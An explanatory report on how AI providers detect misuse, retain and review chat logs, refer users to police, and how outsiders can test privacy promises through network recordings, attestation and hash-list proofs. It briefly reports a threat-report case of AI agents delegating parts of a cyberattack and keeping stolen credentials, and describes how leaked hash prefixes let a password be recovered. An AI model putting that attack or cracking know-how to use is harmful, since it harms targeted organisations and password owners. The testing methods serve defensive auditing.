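According to the same article, as of early September neither company had disclosed what counts as a "cyberattack" or as "unsafe", or had published an independent audit. The missing definitions matter to security researchers, whose legitimate work probing servers can look much like an attack. It was also unclear whether a court could obtain logs in a customer's storage through a lawsuit against the AI company.

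OpenAI has since published an implementation guide, and its documentation refers to a technical white paper on PSP. Anthropic has a white paper on its June policy. These documents let outsiders look for flaws in a design, but they can't show that the software in use follows it. Showing that would take a technical check such as remote attestation, in which a computer proves which program it is running. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* for combining attestation with encryption, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because providers change their classifiers often, and inspecting one version is of little use for checking the next.

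Gogia considers the general approach entirely workable, since security teams have used derived signals for a generation. He expects verification to be the hard part. He also observes that these designs shift investigation to the customer. A large bank has analysts for this, but a 20-person software company may receive an alert it can't interpret about its customers' conversations with a product built on the model. It would then have to decide whether to read those conversations.

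The banks that helped to design EFS were satisfied with the division of work. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," Wells Fargo said in Anthropic's announcement. Keeping custody protects customers well against some of the harms a tool like this can cause, because the provider's staff can't browse the conversations and a thief who breaks into the provider's systems doesn't find every customer's conversations in one place. It protects them much less against a provider that breaks its promises, but a customer who seriously expects that shouldn't send the provider its data at all.

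### Studying use without reading individual chats

Providers also want to know in general what people do with their models, including harmful uses that nobody has thought to write a classifier for. They can learn this from summaries of many conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described an early system of this kind, called Clio. It worked roughly like this:

1. A language model wrote a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
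2. Software converted the summaries into lists of numbers and grouped those with similar meanings.
3. A language model gave each group a title and a description.
4. The system dropped groups that came from too few accounts or conversations, and a model checked the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Analysts browsed the groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

Anthropic tested the privacy of this process by having a model rate how much private information was left after each stage, and found very little at the end. The test is reasonable but limited, because a model can miss a detail that identifies someone only to people who know them.

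Another weakness is that the minimum group size protects a person only if the other accounts in the group belong to other people. Suppose a group needs 100 accounts, and an attacker who can read the published descriptions opens 99 accounts and fills them with conversations like one a particular person might have had. If that person's conversation joins the group, the description may include a detail that only that person supplied. The instructions to the models make this less likely but don't rule it out.

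Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of inference. An analysis has it if adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result:

Pr(result with the person's data) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.5, one person's conversations can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. The analyst can meet this standard when publishing the number of accounts in a group by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A group of 1,000 accounts would still appear as roughly 1,000. The attacker's 99 planted accounts would no longer help much, because the noise would hide whether the group held 99 or 100 accounts. Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts, because the analyst can't simply add a random number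 to a sentence.

The guarantee also limits how well such an analysis can detect misuse, because one attacker's data, like anyone else's, hardly affects the result. A network of 50 accounts that all write the same kind of fraudulent message would stand out against noise of 2.8, but the noise would hide the thief with the bank's key. A provider can therefore use differentially private analysis to discover new kinds of misuse and large campaigns, but needs another method to find a single offender.

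Aggregate analysis reduces how many conversations people read, but the provider still collects just as much, because the software has to process every conversation. The provider could keep conversations for less time if it summarized them immediately and then deleted the originals.

### What longer retention has caught

Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. The best public example comes from its September 2026 threat report. According to Pogorelec, the report documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

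The case confirms that real attacks extend over many sessions. It is weaker evidence for the 30-day rule, because Pogorelec doesn't say how Anthropic found the operation. A classifier may have flagged a single request, or a victim may have complained. Even then, stored conversations would have helped Anthropic work out what the agents had done and whom they had attacked. But providers could get that benefit by keeping only the conversations of suspicious accounts.

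Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview of PSP reports how many attacks were revealed only by comparing requests, or how many innocent customers that comparison flagged, or explains why the period should be 30 days. In the invented example above, a patient attacker could spread the 200 requests over 60 days instead of 30. Any 30-day window would then contain about 100 of them, and the chance of reaching eight flags in a given window would fall from 79% to about 13%. A longer window would catch more such attackers, and a shorter one might catch nearly as many hasty attackers as the 30-day window does.

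Without collecting anything new, providers could measure how much stored traffic they need to detect misuse. They could test their detection software on attacks they have already confirmed, using the last day, the last week and the last 30 days of stored traffic, and publish the share of attacks detected and the false alarms for each period. If the software detected nearly as many attacks with a week of traffic as with 30 days, keeping everyone's conversations for the other 23 days would be hard to justify.

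## Setting retention limits and restricting who reads the data

An operator that deletes data after a fixed period holds a steady amount, equal to the amount it collects each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps the data. A chatbot service that receives a million conversations a day and deletes them after 30 days holds 30 million at any time. A seven-day limit would cut that to 7 million.

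Operators often keep flagged conversations longer. Anthropic, for example, allows itself two years. Suppose classifiers flag 0.1% of conversations, or 1,000 a day, and the operator copies them to a separate store for two years. That store grows to 1,000 × 730 = 730,000 conversations, and shortening the general limit to seven days doesn't remove any of them. They are also the most sensitive conversations the operator has. A thief wouldn't have to search them for damaging material, as with the 7 million in the general store, because the classifiers have already picked it out.

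Deleting false alarms is the best way to shrink the store of flagged conversations. If reviewers dismiss 90% of flags within 14 days and the software deletes those conversations at once, the store holds at most 900 × 14 = 12,600 conversations awaiting dismissal and 100 × 730 = 73,000 others. That is 88% fewer conversations than before, and most of the people whose conversations are deleted had done nothing wrong.

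A short retention limit protects best against a thief who copies everything once and leaves. An intruder who stays for 60 days also gets the conversations that arrive in that time, so cutting the limit from 30 days to seven reduces the total stolen by only about a quarter, from 90 million conversations to 67 million.

### What Tea and Discord still held

Tea is an app on which women discuss the men they date. In its early days, it required each new user to submit a selfie and a photo of an identity document, to make sure that only women joined. In July 2025 hackers took about 72,000 images from an old storage system. Around 13,000 were the selfies and identity photos, and the rest came from posts, comments and direct messages.

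Willison's *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* quotes the company's explanation that it had never moved some early data to its newer, better protected system. Tea had stopped requiring IDs in 2023, at least a year and a half before the theft. Many of the photos also contained the coordinates of where users took them, and maps of Tea's users soon circulated online. Tea could have removed the coordinates when users uploaded the photos, without making the identity check any harder.

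Tea at first said it had no evidence that the hackers had taken anything else, as Fortune (2025) reported. Within days it confirmed that somebody had also accessed direct messages, according to The Associated Press' *Tea, the dating app designed to be safe for women, shuts down* (2025). Willison puts the number at more than a million, some of them from that same week. A retention limit would have fully protected the identity documents, because Tea no longer needed them. It would have helped less with the messages, since some were only days old and users presumably wanted to keep their conversations.

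In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach that had exposed users' identity documents. Users could send customer support a photo of an official document to dispute Discord's decision about their age. Discord said in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that an intruder seeking a ransom had compromised 5CA, an outside firm that handled support. The breach may have exposed the documents of about 70,000 users. The intruder may also have taken names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards, and messages to support staff.

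Other accounts of the breach disagree with Discord's. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos of documents, though people demanding a ransom have a reason to exaggerate. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy software, 5CA denied that it handled identity documents for Discord or that anyone had hacked its systems, but accepted that human error might have played a part. If the two companies can't agree on who held the documents, it is unlikely that either was checking that they had been deleted.

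An age appeal has a yes-or-no answer, so once a reviewer has decided, the operator can record "adult, checked on 3 May" and delete the document. Discord didn't explain in its statement how long anyone was supposed to keep the photos after the review. If users had sent 500 documents a day, 70,000 would be 140 days' worth. Deleting each one two days after it arrived would have left about 1,000 available to steal.

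### What overrides a stated limit

A promise to delete data after 30 days generally has exceptions for preventing harm and for complying with the law. Under the harm exception, the operator itself decides how long it needs the data, so it can end up keeping the data permanently if nobody closes an investigation.

Under the second, operators have to preserve and report suspected CSAM, and the data then leaves their control. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of people involved is smaller, because OpenAI sometimes files several reports about one user or one image. A report may include information about the user and the child, as well as the illegal material itself, and OpenAI says NCMEC passes it on to the police. If a report is mistaken, deleting the file at OpenAI doesn't delete the copies that NCMEC and the police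 have received, so the operator needs a way to send them a correction.

Court orders can override a company's promise to delete data. In the spring of 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to look for users who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, whose deleted chats OpenAI had promised to erase within 30 days, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations, and the court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

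*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the news publishers had named. OpenAI keeps the old data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can open.

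A short retention period offers little protection while such an order is in force. If a court stopped deletion for 120 days at the imaginary service above, the store would grow from 30 million conversations to 150 million, or from 7 million to 127 million with a seven-day limit. The shorter limit does protect conversations from before the order, since a court can't make an operator preserve what it has already erased.

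The publishers also wanted to read conversations. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million and cited a computer scientist who considered that statistically sufficient, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI objected when the Times demanded 20 million complete conversations. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it had proposed searching the sample for chats that might contain text from the newspaper and handing over only those, but that the Times refused. The post doesn't mention that OpenAI had suggested the sample size.

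A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the conversations, taking into account that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million in another case. OpenAI complied after losing its appeal. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that it first removed or masked personal details, and that its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying irrelevant material. Software that removes personal details makes mistakes. If one conversation in 1,000 still identified its author, that would be 20,000 of the 20 million conversations.

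The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, and presumably consisted of chats that users had left in their histories, where no 30-day limit applied. Few people delete old chats one by one, so an operator that wants to keep less data has to offer automatic expiry for saved conversations, preferably on by default. OpenAI also said in its post that it was developing encryption that would keep users' chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. That could prevent courts from obtaining readable copies of most conversations, but OpenAI also plans to let its safety software pass serious cases to human reviewers, so some readable copies would remain.

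### Who reads conversations, and for what purpose

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They rate the replies, and their instructions include making the chatbot less flattering and less likely to talk as if it were human. OpenAI doesn't show them usernames and tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

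The contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. A reviewer may need it to judge whether a personalised reply makes sense. But a town, an occupation and an unusual illness can together identify someone even without a name, and the summary may combine facts the user mentioned months apart.

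*OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the contractors' work is product evaluation, separate from the safety review that looks for threats and self-harm. A user who accepts that somebody may read a conversation about building a bomb has not necessarily agreed that a contractor may read one about a divorce to check whether the chatbot used too many emojis.

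| | Safety review | Product evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations it needs | Those that software has flagged | A sample of ordinary ones |
| What the reader decides | Whether the user broke the rules or may hurt somebody | Whether the reply was good |
| Link to the account | Necessary, so that the operator can act | Unnecessary |
| Could it use volunteers only? | No, because offenders wouldn't volunteer | Mostly |

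Operators differ in how they choose whose conversations to evaluate. OpenAI may use consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out. Anthropic told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that it also uses human review, and Constantin adds that this applies to users who have switched a setting on. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that contractors working on personalising its AI may see certain personal information. People who agree to share their chats may use the chatbot differently from everyone else, so a sample of volunteers may be unrepresentative. An operator can partly correct for this by paying people to hold the kinds of conversation that volunteers rarely share.

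A contractor is unlikely to read any one person's conversations. If 300 contractors each read 50 conversations a day for 250 days a year, they would read 3.75 million. Even if every conversation came from a different person, that would be about 1 in 240 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. But strangers would still have read something that millions of people may have thought was private. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine this happening.

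OpenAI could at least tell users plainly that people may read their chats. 404 Media asked where it does this, and OpenAI pointed to a help page only after the article came out. Google's Gemini, by contrast, displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to tell users when it collected the conversations, even if no contractor could work out who had written them. The argument rests on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the duty to inform people depends on what the collecting company knows about them, not on what the recipient knows.

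If pressing a "thumbs down" feedback button sends the whole conversation to the evaluation team, a complaint about one poor answer can put everything the user wrote before it under a longer retention limit. The team's copy may remain even if the user later deletes the chat. The operator can avoid this by sending only the rated reply and the question before it, showing the user what will be sent, and deleting the copy when the user deletes the original.

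Safety reviewers need more access, but there can be far fewer of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. Restricting access this tightly protects users' privacy but delays help for people in danger, so the number of reviewers should depend on how long urgent cases wait.

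Reviewers should receive cases from a queue and have no way to search for a person by name. The council worker in Herefordshire could open the files of relatives and acquaintances because the system let workers choose which records to open. With a queue, a reviewer would see an acquaintance's conversation only by chance. Investigators sometimes need to look up an account, and a second person should approve each search.

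### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how a conversation can lead to a police report:

1. Software, including classifiers and lists of known material, flags an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including surrounding messages and earlier behaviour, and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. A smaller number of cases go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
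4. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

When a user is at risk of suicide, ChatGPT instead directs them to crisis services, and OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

The policy had been stricter in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged the account of a person in Canada. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it for breaking its rules on violence. CP24 (2026) reported that staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not justify it. Eight months later, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that left eight people dead. About a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some had wanted to contact the police, according to the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *Before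 Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision not to report the account in a letter to the Canadian government. The reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning". Several months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting, because people who plan violence don't always tell a chatbot the target, the method and the date. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account. After the police released the attacker's name, the company also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account despite the ban.

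The letter is dated 26 February, about two weeks after the shooting, so OpenAI had apparently loosened its criteria before the attack. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, it would presumably have reported this one in time. That is a good reason to keep the conversations behind a serious ban for longer than 30 days and to reread them whenever the criteria change. The case doesn't support keeping everyone else's conversations longer, because the software had already found this account.

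OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses. DW reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's complaint that OpenAI would not give it the conversations, although the company had contacted the federal police after the shooting to offer information about the account. The attorney general has also asked Canada to change its criminal law to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about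 the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September. In the first half of 2026, governments asked it for the content of conversations about 73 times a quarter, so the company may now approach the police nearly three times as often as governments ask it for content. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave no breakdown by outcome, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on these cases in early 2027.

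There is a serious case for reporting more users to the police. A chatbot company may see signs of a planned attack before anyone else. Banning the user just stops the company from seeing what happens next, and in Tumbler Ridge the ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. The police can also check things the company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or neighbours have complained. A wrong report can do real harm, but failing to report someone could allow an attack that can't be undone.

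Lowering the threshold would mostly add people who were never going to attack anyone. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 900 million users plan an attack in a given year and reveal it in their chats. If OpenAI's reviewers found all 100 but also wrongly flagged one in a million of the others, they would report about 900 harmless people to the police. Some would be novelists, and others would be describing an angry thought they had no intention of acting on. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

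The other objection is that reporting discourages people from asking for help. Somebody frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because they can't tell a person, and ChatGPT can then try to calm them and direct them to a professional. If they expect the police, they may say nothing. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year and one in 100 prevents a killing, which saves eight lives. Suppose also that talking to the chatbot prevents a killing for one in 10,000 of the people who confide such thoughts. The policy would then do more harm than good if it silenced more than 80,000 of them. Because 80,000 is fewer than one in 10,000 users, the harm could outweigh the benefit and still be hard to notice.

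OpenAI could look for it by counting how many conversations mention violent thoughts before and after a widely reported referral to the police, and comparing that change with the change for a sensitive subject that never leads to a referral, such as debt. This would need only daily totals, so no one would have to read the conversations.

Until somebody has measured this, OpenAI's current threshold of an imminent and credible risk to others seems about right, as long as people make the decision and send the police only the relevant messages. Extending it to suicide would be a mistake in most cases, because far more people have suicidal thoughts than plan attacks, and it would discourage the people it was meant to protect from talking about them. One change OpenAI announced in October carries a similar risk. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence,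 and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. That makes ChatGPT harder to use for planning an attack, but it also cuts off somebody who may have come for help.

### A retention schedule

Each kind of user data needs its own retention limit, because the purposes for keeping the data end at different times. The periods in the table are suggestions for a service that runs a chatbot, checks some users' ages and accepts reports of intimate images. An operator should adjust them to fit its legal duties and what it finds, through testing, that it needs to detect misuse.

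| Data | Keep for | Who may extend the period |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 7 days | Head of legal, for a court order |
| Flagged conversations awaiting review | 14 days | Head of safety, for one case at a time |
| Conversations behind a confirmed serious violation | 2 years | Head of legal, for a court order or police investigation |
| Identity documents | 2 days after the decision | Head of support, during an appeal |
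| Hashes or prefixes from password checks | Not stored | Nobody |
| Hashes of reported intimate images | Until the person withdraws them | Nobody |
| Classifier scores | 60 days, as a count for each account | Head of safety, for one case at a time |
| Logs of who opened which record | 3 years | Head of security |

Scores can be kept longer than conversations because a count of flags reveals much less than the text, and software can use it to look further back for slow attacks. Hashes of intimate images have no fixed limit because deleting one ends the protection it gives, and a former partner could wait until then to share the image. Access logs have to be kept longer than the data they cover. Otherwise an employee could read a conversation shortly before its deletion, and the evidence would disappear soon after. Each log entry should contain the employee's name, the time, the reason and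 a record number, but none of the text.

Each exception to the retention limit needs one named owner, a list of the records it covers, a reason and an end date. If the owner doesn't renew the exception by that date, the software should delete the records. Data under a court order should be kept in a separate store that reviewers and product teams can't open, as OpenAI arranged for its logs. The operator can't set an end date for a court order, so the head of legal should check every month whether it still applies.

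Backups lengthen every period in the table. If the operator deletes conversations from its main system after seven days but keeps each backup for 35 days, the last copy disappears after 42 days. The operator should either tell users 42 days or encrypt each day's conversations with a separate key and destroy that key on the eighth day, which makes the backup copies unreadable too. This works only if the backups don't include the keys.

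The operator can test deletion as follows:

1. Staff create 100 invented conversations, each containing a different random phrase. They spread these across the service's features, so that some include an uploaded file, some trigger a classifier and some end with a press of the feedback button.
2. The next day, they search every system for the phrases, including those of outside contractors, and write down each place where one turns up. This often reveals copies that nobody had planned.
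3. The day after each limit expires, they search again. Anything they find is a failure. If deletion misses 3% of conversations at random, the chance that at least one of the 100 survives is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.
4. They list every storage system the organisation pays for, including any that no longer receive data, and look up the age of the oldest record in each.

Tea needed the last step, checking the oldest record, which would have found identity photos from before February 2024. Invented accounts created in 2025 might have passed the test because they would have gone into Tea's new system, while the photos stayed in the old one.

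## Testing whether a tool keeps its privacy promises

An operator's staff can search its systems for data that should have been deleted. Customers and outside researchers usually can't, so how well they can check a promise depends on where the evidence is.

| Where the evidence is | Example of a promise | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | "Your password never leaves your device" | Record what the device sends |
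| Program code | "We compute the hash with PDQ" | Read the code |
| Cryptography or hardware | "Our staff can't read your conversations" | Check who holds the keys, or what the hardware certifies |
| The operator's systems | "We delete everything after 30 days" | Mostly take the operator's word |

Whether a customer can check some promises depends on the tool's design. If the operator holds the keys and has merely told its employees not to look, the customer has to take the operator's word that data is "not readable by staff." A customer who holds the only key can check that staff can't read at least the stored copies.

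A privacy label such as "k-anonymity" is harder to test than a statement about what data a tool sends. Weir (2018), in *Submitting Partial Password Hashes to Pwned Password Lookup*, objected to using that label for the Pwned Passwords prefix search because the operator often knows who is asking, and preferred to call the search a leak of part of the password's hash. A tester should translate the label into a statement such as "only the first five characters of the SHA-1 hash leave the device", then check it against a recording of the tool's network traffic.

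### Recording what a checker sends

Anyone with an ordinary browser can test a web page that checks passwords. The tester should use a made-up password, because by the time they find out that a page is dishonest, it will already have received whatever they typed.

1. Generate a random password of 30 characters that nobody will ever use. In a separate program, compute its SHA-1, SHA-256 and MD5 hashes.
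2. Open a fresh browser profile without extensions. Open the developer tools and choose the Network tab, which lists the requests a page makes.
3. Load the checker and type the password slowly, about one character a second. Note any request that goes out before the last character.
4. Submit the password and leave the page open for a few minutes, in case it sends something later.
5. Save the recording and search it for the password, for each full hash, and for the same values in Base64, a common way of writing data as text. If any of them turns up, the page has failed.
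6. Repeat with a random password of 10,000 characters, or as many as the box accepts. If a request grows by thousands of characters, it probably contains the password in an encrypted form that a search would miss.
7. Look in the browser's storage for the password, since a page can save it and send it on the next visit. Repeat the whole test after every update.

The slow typing in step 3 would have exposed a real fault in Passbolt, an open-source password manager that checks new passwords against Pwned Passwords. Quarkslab, a security company, used the Network tab to examine its requests. Each contained only a five-character hash prefix, as it should. But once the password reached eight characters, Passbolt's browser extension sent a request whenever the user paused for 0.3 seconds, so a slow typist sent a new prefix with each further character.

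Each prefix reveals 20 bits, so the four that Passbolt sent while someone typed an 11-character password reveal 80 in total. That is enough to identify a random password drawn from 92 symbols, which contains about 72 bits. Quarkslab estimated that its program would need at most 15 days to find such a password on a laptop, or five hours on eight graphics cards that cost $4 an hour to rent. For a 17-character password that began with eight lowercase letters, the laptop found those letters in six seconds and the rest in a fraction of a second. A tester who pasted in a complete password would have seen only one harmless request. Quarkslab found that another password manager, 1Password, queried the service only when the user saved the password.

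If a tool hashes pictures, the tester can also measure how much data it sends. A phone photo is typically several megabytes and a PDQ hash is 32 bytes, so an upload of a few kilobytes can't contain the full photo. It could contain a small thumbnail, so the tester also has to inspect the contents of the requests. Someone testing StopNCII.org with a harmless picture should stop before submitting the case, to avoid registering that picture's hash. This leaves the submission step untested, but someone with a real picture to register can check how much data is uploaded during that step.

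### Telling a faithful client from a harvesting page

Anyone can query Pwned Passwords, so anyone can put a search box in front of it, and a line such as "zero logs" costs nothing to add. The line is about the site's servers, where visitors can't look. Visitors can check what the page does:

- **It gives the right answers.** For "password", a faithful client requests the prefix 5BAA6 from api.pwnedpasswords.com and reports a match. For a long random string it reports none. Equifax's lookup page, which gave a made-up surname the same reply as a real one, would have failed this kind of test.
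- **It admits failure.** If the tester disconnects from the internet after loading the page, the check can't run. A page that still calls the password safe, instead of reporting a failed check as Çapan's script does, is making up the answer.
- **It sends nothing else that depends on the password.** A harvesting page can send a perfectly correct query to Pwned Passwords and a copy of the password to its owner. Seeing the right request is therefore not enough.

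Some sites may pass the query through their own server. If the browser sends that server only the prefix, the site's owner learns no more than Pwned Passwords would, but becomes one more party that can link prefixes to network addresses. If the browser sends the password itself, no promise about logs can make up for that. People seldom have a reason to check a real password on an unfamiliar site, because Have I Been Pwned's own page, or a password manager that already stores the password, can run the same check.

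### Code that changes between visits

A website can send different code each time somebody opens it. If a site harvested passwords on a random 1% of visits, a single test would miss it 99% of the time, and a tester would need 299 visits for a 95% chance of catching it. A site could also harvest passwords only from visitors on one company's network, and tests run from elsewhere would never detect it.

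Signed releases address part of this problem. The developer publishes the program as a numbered version and signs it with a secret key, and the user's device rejects any file that doesn't match the signature. The program then stays the same until the next update, and two users can compare hashes to confirm they have the same program. A dishonest developer could still sign a special version for one victim. A public log of releases makes that riskier if devices install only logged versions, because the special version would then have to appear in the log.

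A signature confirms who released a file, but not that the file matches the source code the developer published. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit. If several unconnected people do this and the hashes of their files match the released file's, any harmful code the developer added must be in the published source, but someone still has to check the source for it.

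Çapan's password checker is a short script that runs as written, but a reviewer who read only the script might overlook outside settings that could change its behaviour. The script uses the download program curl, which normally loads the user's settings file, and a setting there could record traffic or turn off certificate checks. Çapan therefore makes curl ignore the file.

### Remote attestation

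Once data reaches a server, the user's own traffic and code no longer reveal what happens to it. Remote attestation lets the user's device check which software the server is running before it sends anything. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's central rule, that devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. In outline, it works like this:

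1. Apple publishes the software image of every production build and records it in a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key built into it.
4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log.
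5. If it finds a match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds two requirements. Staff must have no access that bypasses the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. An attacker should also be unable to target a particular user's data without trying to break into the whole system. A website that can serve harmful code to a single visitor lacks this second protection.

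A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is safe. Every Private Cloud Compute server has to read a request to answer it, and only the software ensures that the request is deleted afterwards. No cryptographic protocol can guarantee that deletion, so researchers have to examine the software itself. Apple lets them run it in a test environment, but *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builds aren't reproducible and that the compiled programs lack the labels that would make them easier to understand.

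flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, concludes that no outsider can confirm that the published source is what runs. That is right about the source code. But a device can still confirm that the server runs the published build, and researchers can study that build by taking it apart. This is slow work, and they may miss things that the source would have made obvious.

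The measurement also has to cover everything that affects how the software behaves. If a program reads an unmeasured settings file, somebody could change the file without the device detecting it. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a similar system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that an attacker could have bypassed the privacy protections. Its first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement. It also describes how the problems were fixed, which is a good argument for commissioning a review before release.

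Finally, the user has to trust whoever makes the hardware. Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the keys that sign its own system's measurements, so attestation gives users only limited guarantees. Apple partly addressed this when it extended the system to Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, and a public ledger lists the hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source design that other operators could adopt, with separately verifiable hardware from Intel and Nvidia.

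Involving a second vendor makes cheating harder, but chips have flaws. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, says new vulnerabilities are found in it every year. Somebody who extracted a chip's signing key could forge proof that the chip was running software it wasn't. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says users also still have to trust outside network operators and abuse monitoring systems.

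Misuse monitoring makes attestation harder to use. Tetali lists frequent software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges. If no employee can read a flagged conversation, the provider has to decide an appeal using only what the customer chooses to disclose. During an incident, engineers may want access that Apple's design rules out.

### Proofs about a secret hash list

Attestation could confirm which matching software runs, but the results also depend on the secret list of hashes the software uses. Critics of Apple's 2021 proposal feared that governments would have political images added to the list.

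Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed protocols to assure the public that named outside groups approved the hash list, that a particular lawful image isn't on it, and that users eventually learn of false matches. They describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing private matching systems.

The first kind would let users confirm for themselves, rather than through an auditor's visit to Apple, that child-safety groups had approved the list. The third kind would let people find out that a reviewer had looked at their innocent photos and cleared them, which they might never have learned under Apple's plan.

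The blinding in Apple's design lets the operator prove that an image is absent from the list without showing the list. For a lawful image with hash *H*, the operator can publish the blinded value *Hᵇ* for that image alone, and anybody can look for it in the table on their phone. In the small example used earlier, which keeps only remainders after dividing by 23, *b* was 5 and the table contained 13. If the lawful image has *H* = 4, the operator publishes the remainder of 4⁵, which is 12. The table has no 12, so the image isn't listed.

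The operator could cheat by using a different power for that image. To rule this out, the operator adds a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same *b*, which doesn't reveal *b*. With standard methods, the value and the proof total about 100 bytes, and an ordinary computer can check them in about a millisecond. Proofs for a million lawful images would need about 100 MB. The operator has to refuse to provide proofs for abuse images, to keep the list secret from offenders. The proofs also cover only images that somebody asked about.

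Approval by outside groups takes far more labour. If reviewers spent ten seconds on each of a million images, one full check would take about 2,800 hours, all spent looking at images of child abuse. An organisation that has already classified the images could sign its own entries instead, but users would then depend on its judgement.

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) proposes such signatures for tools that warn a user or block something on the user's own device. The design also uses a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole list, like the fingerprint that Apple planned to publish. Proving that an entry belongs to a list of two million requires only 21 other hashes, or 672 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

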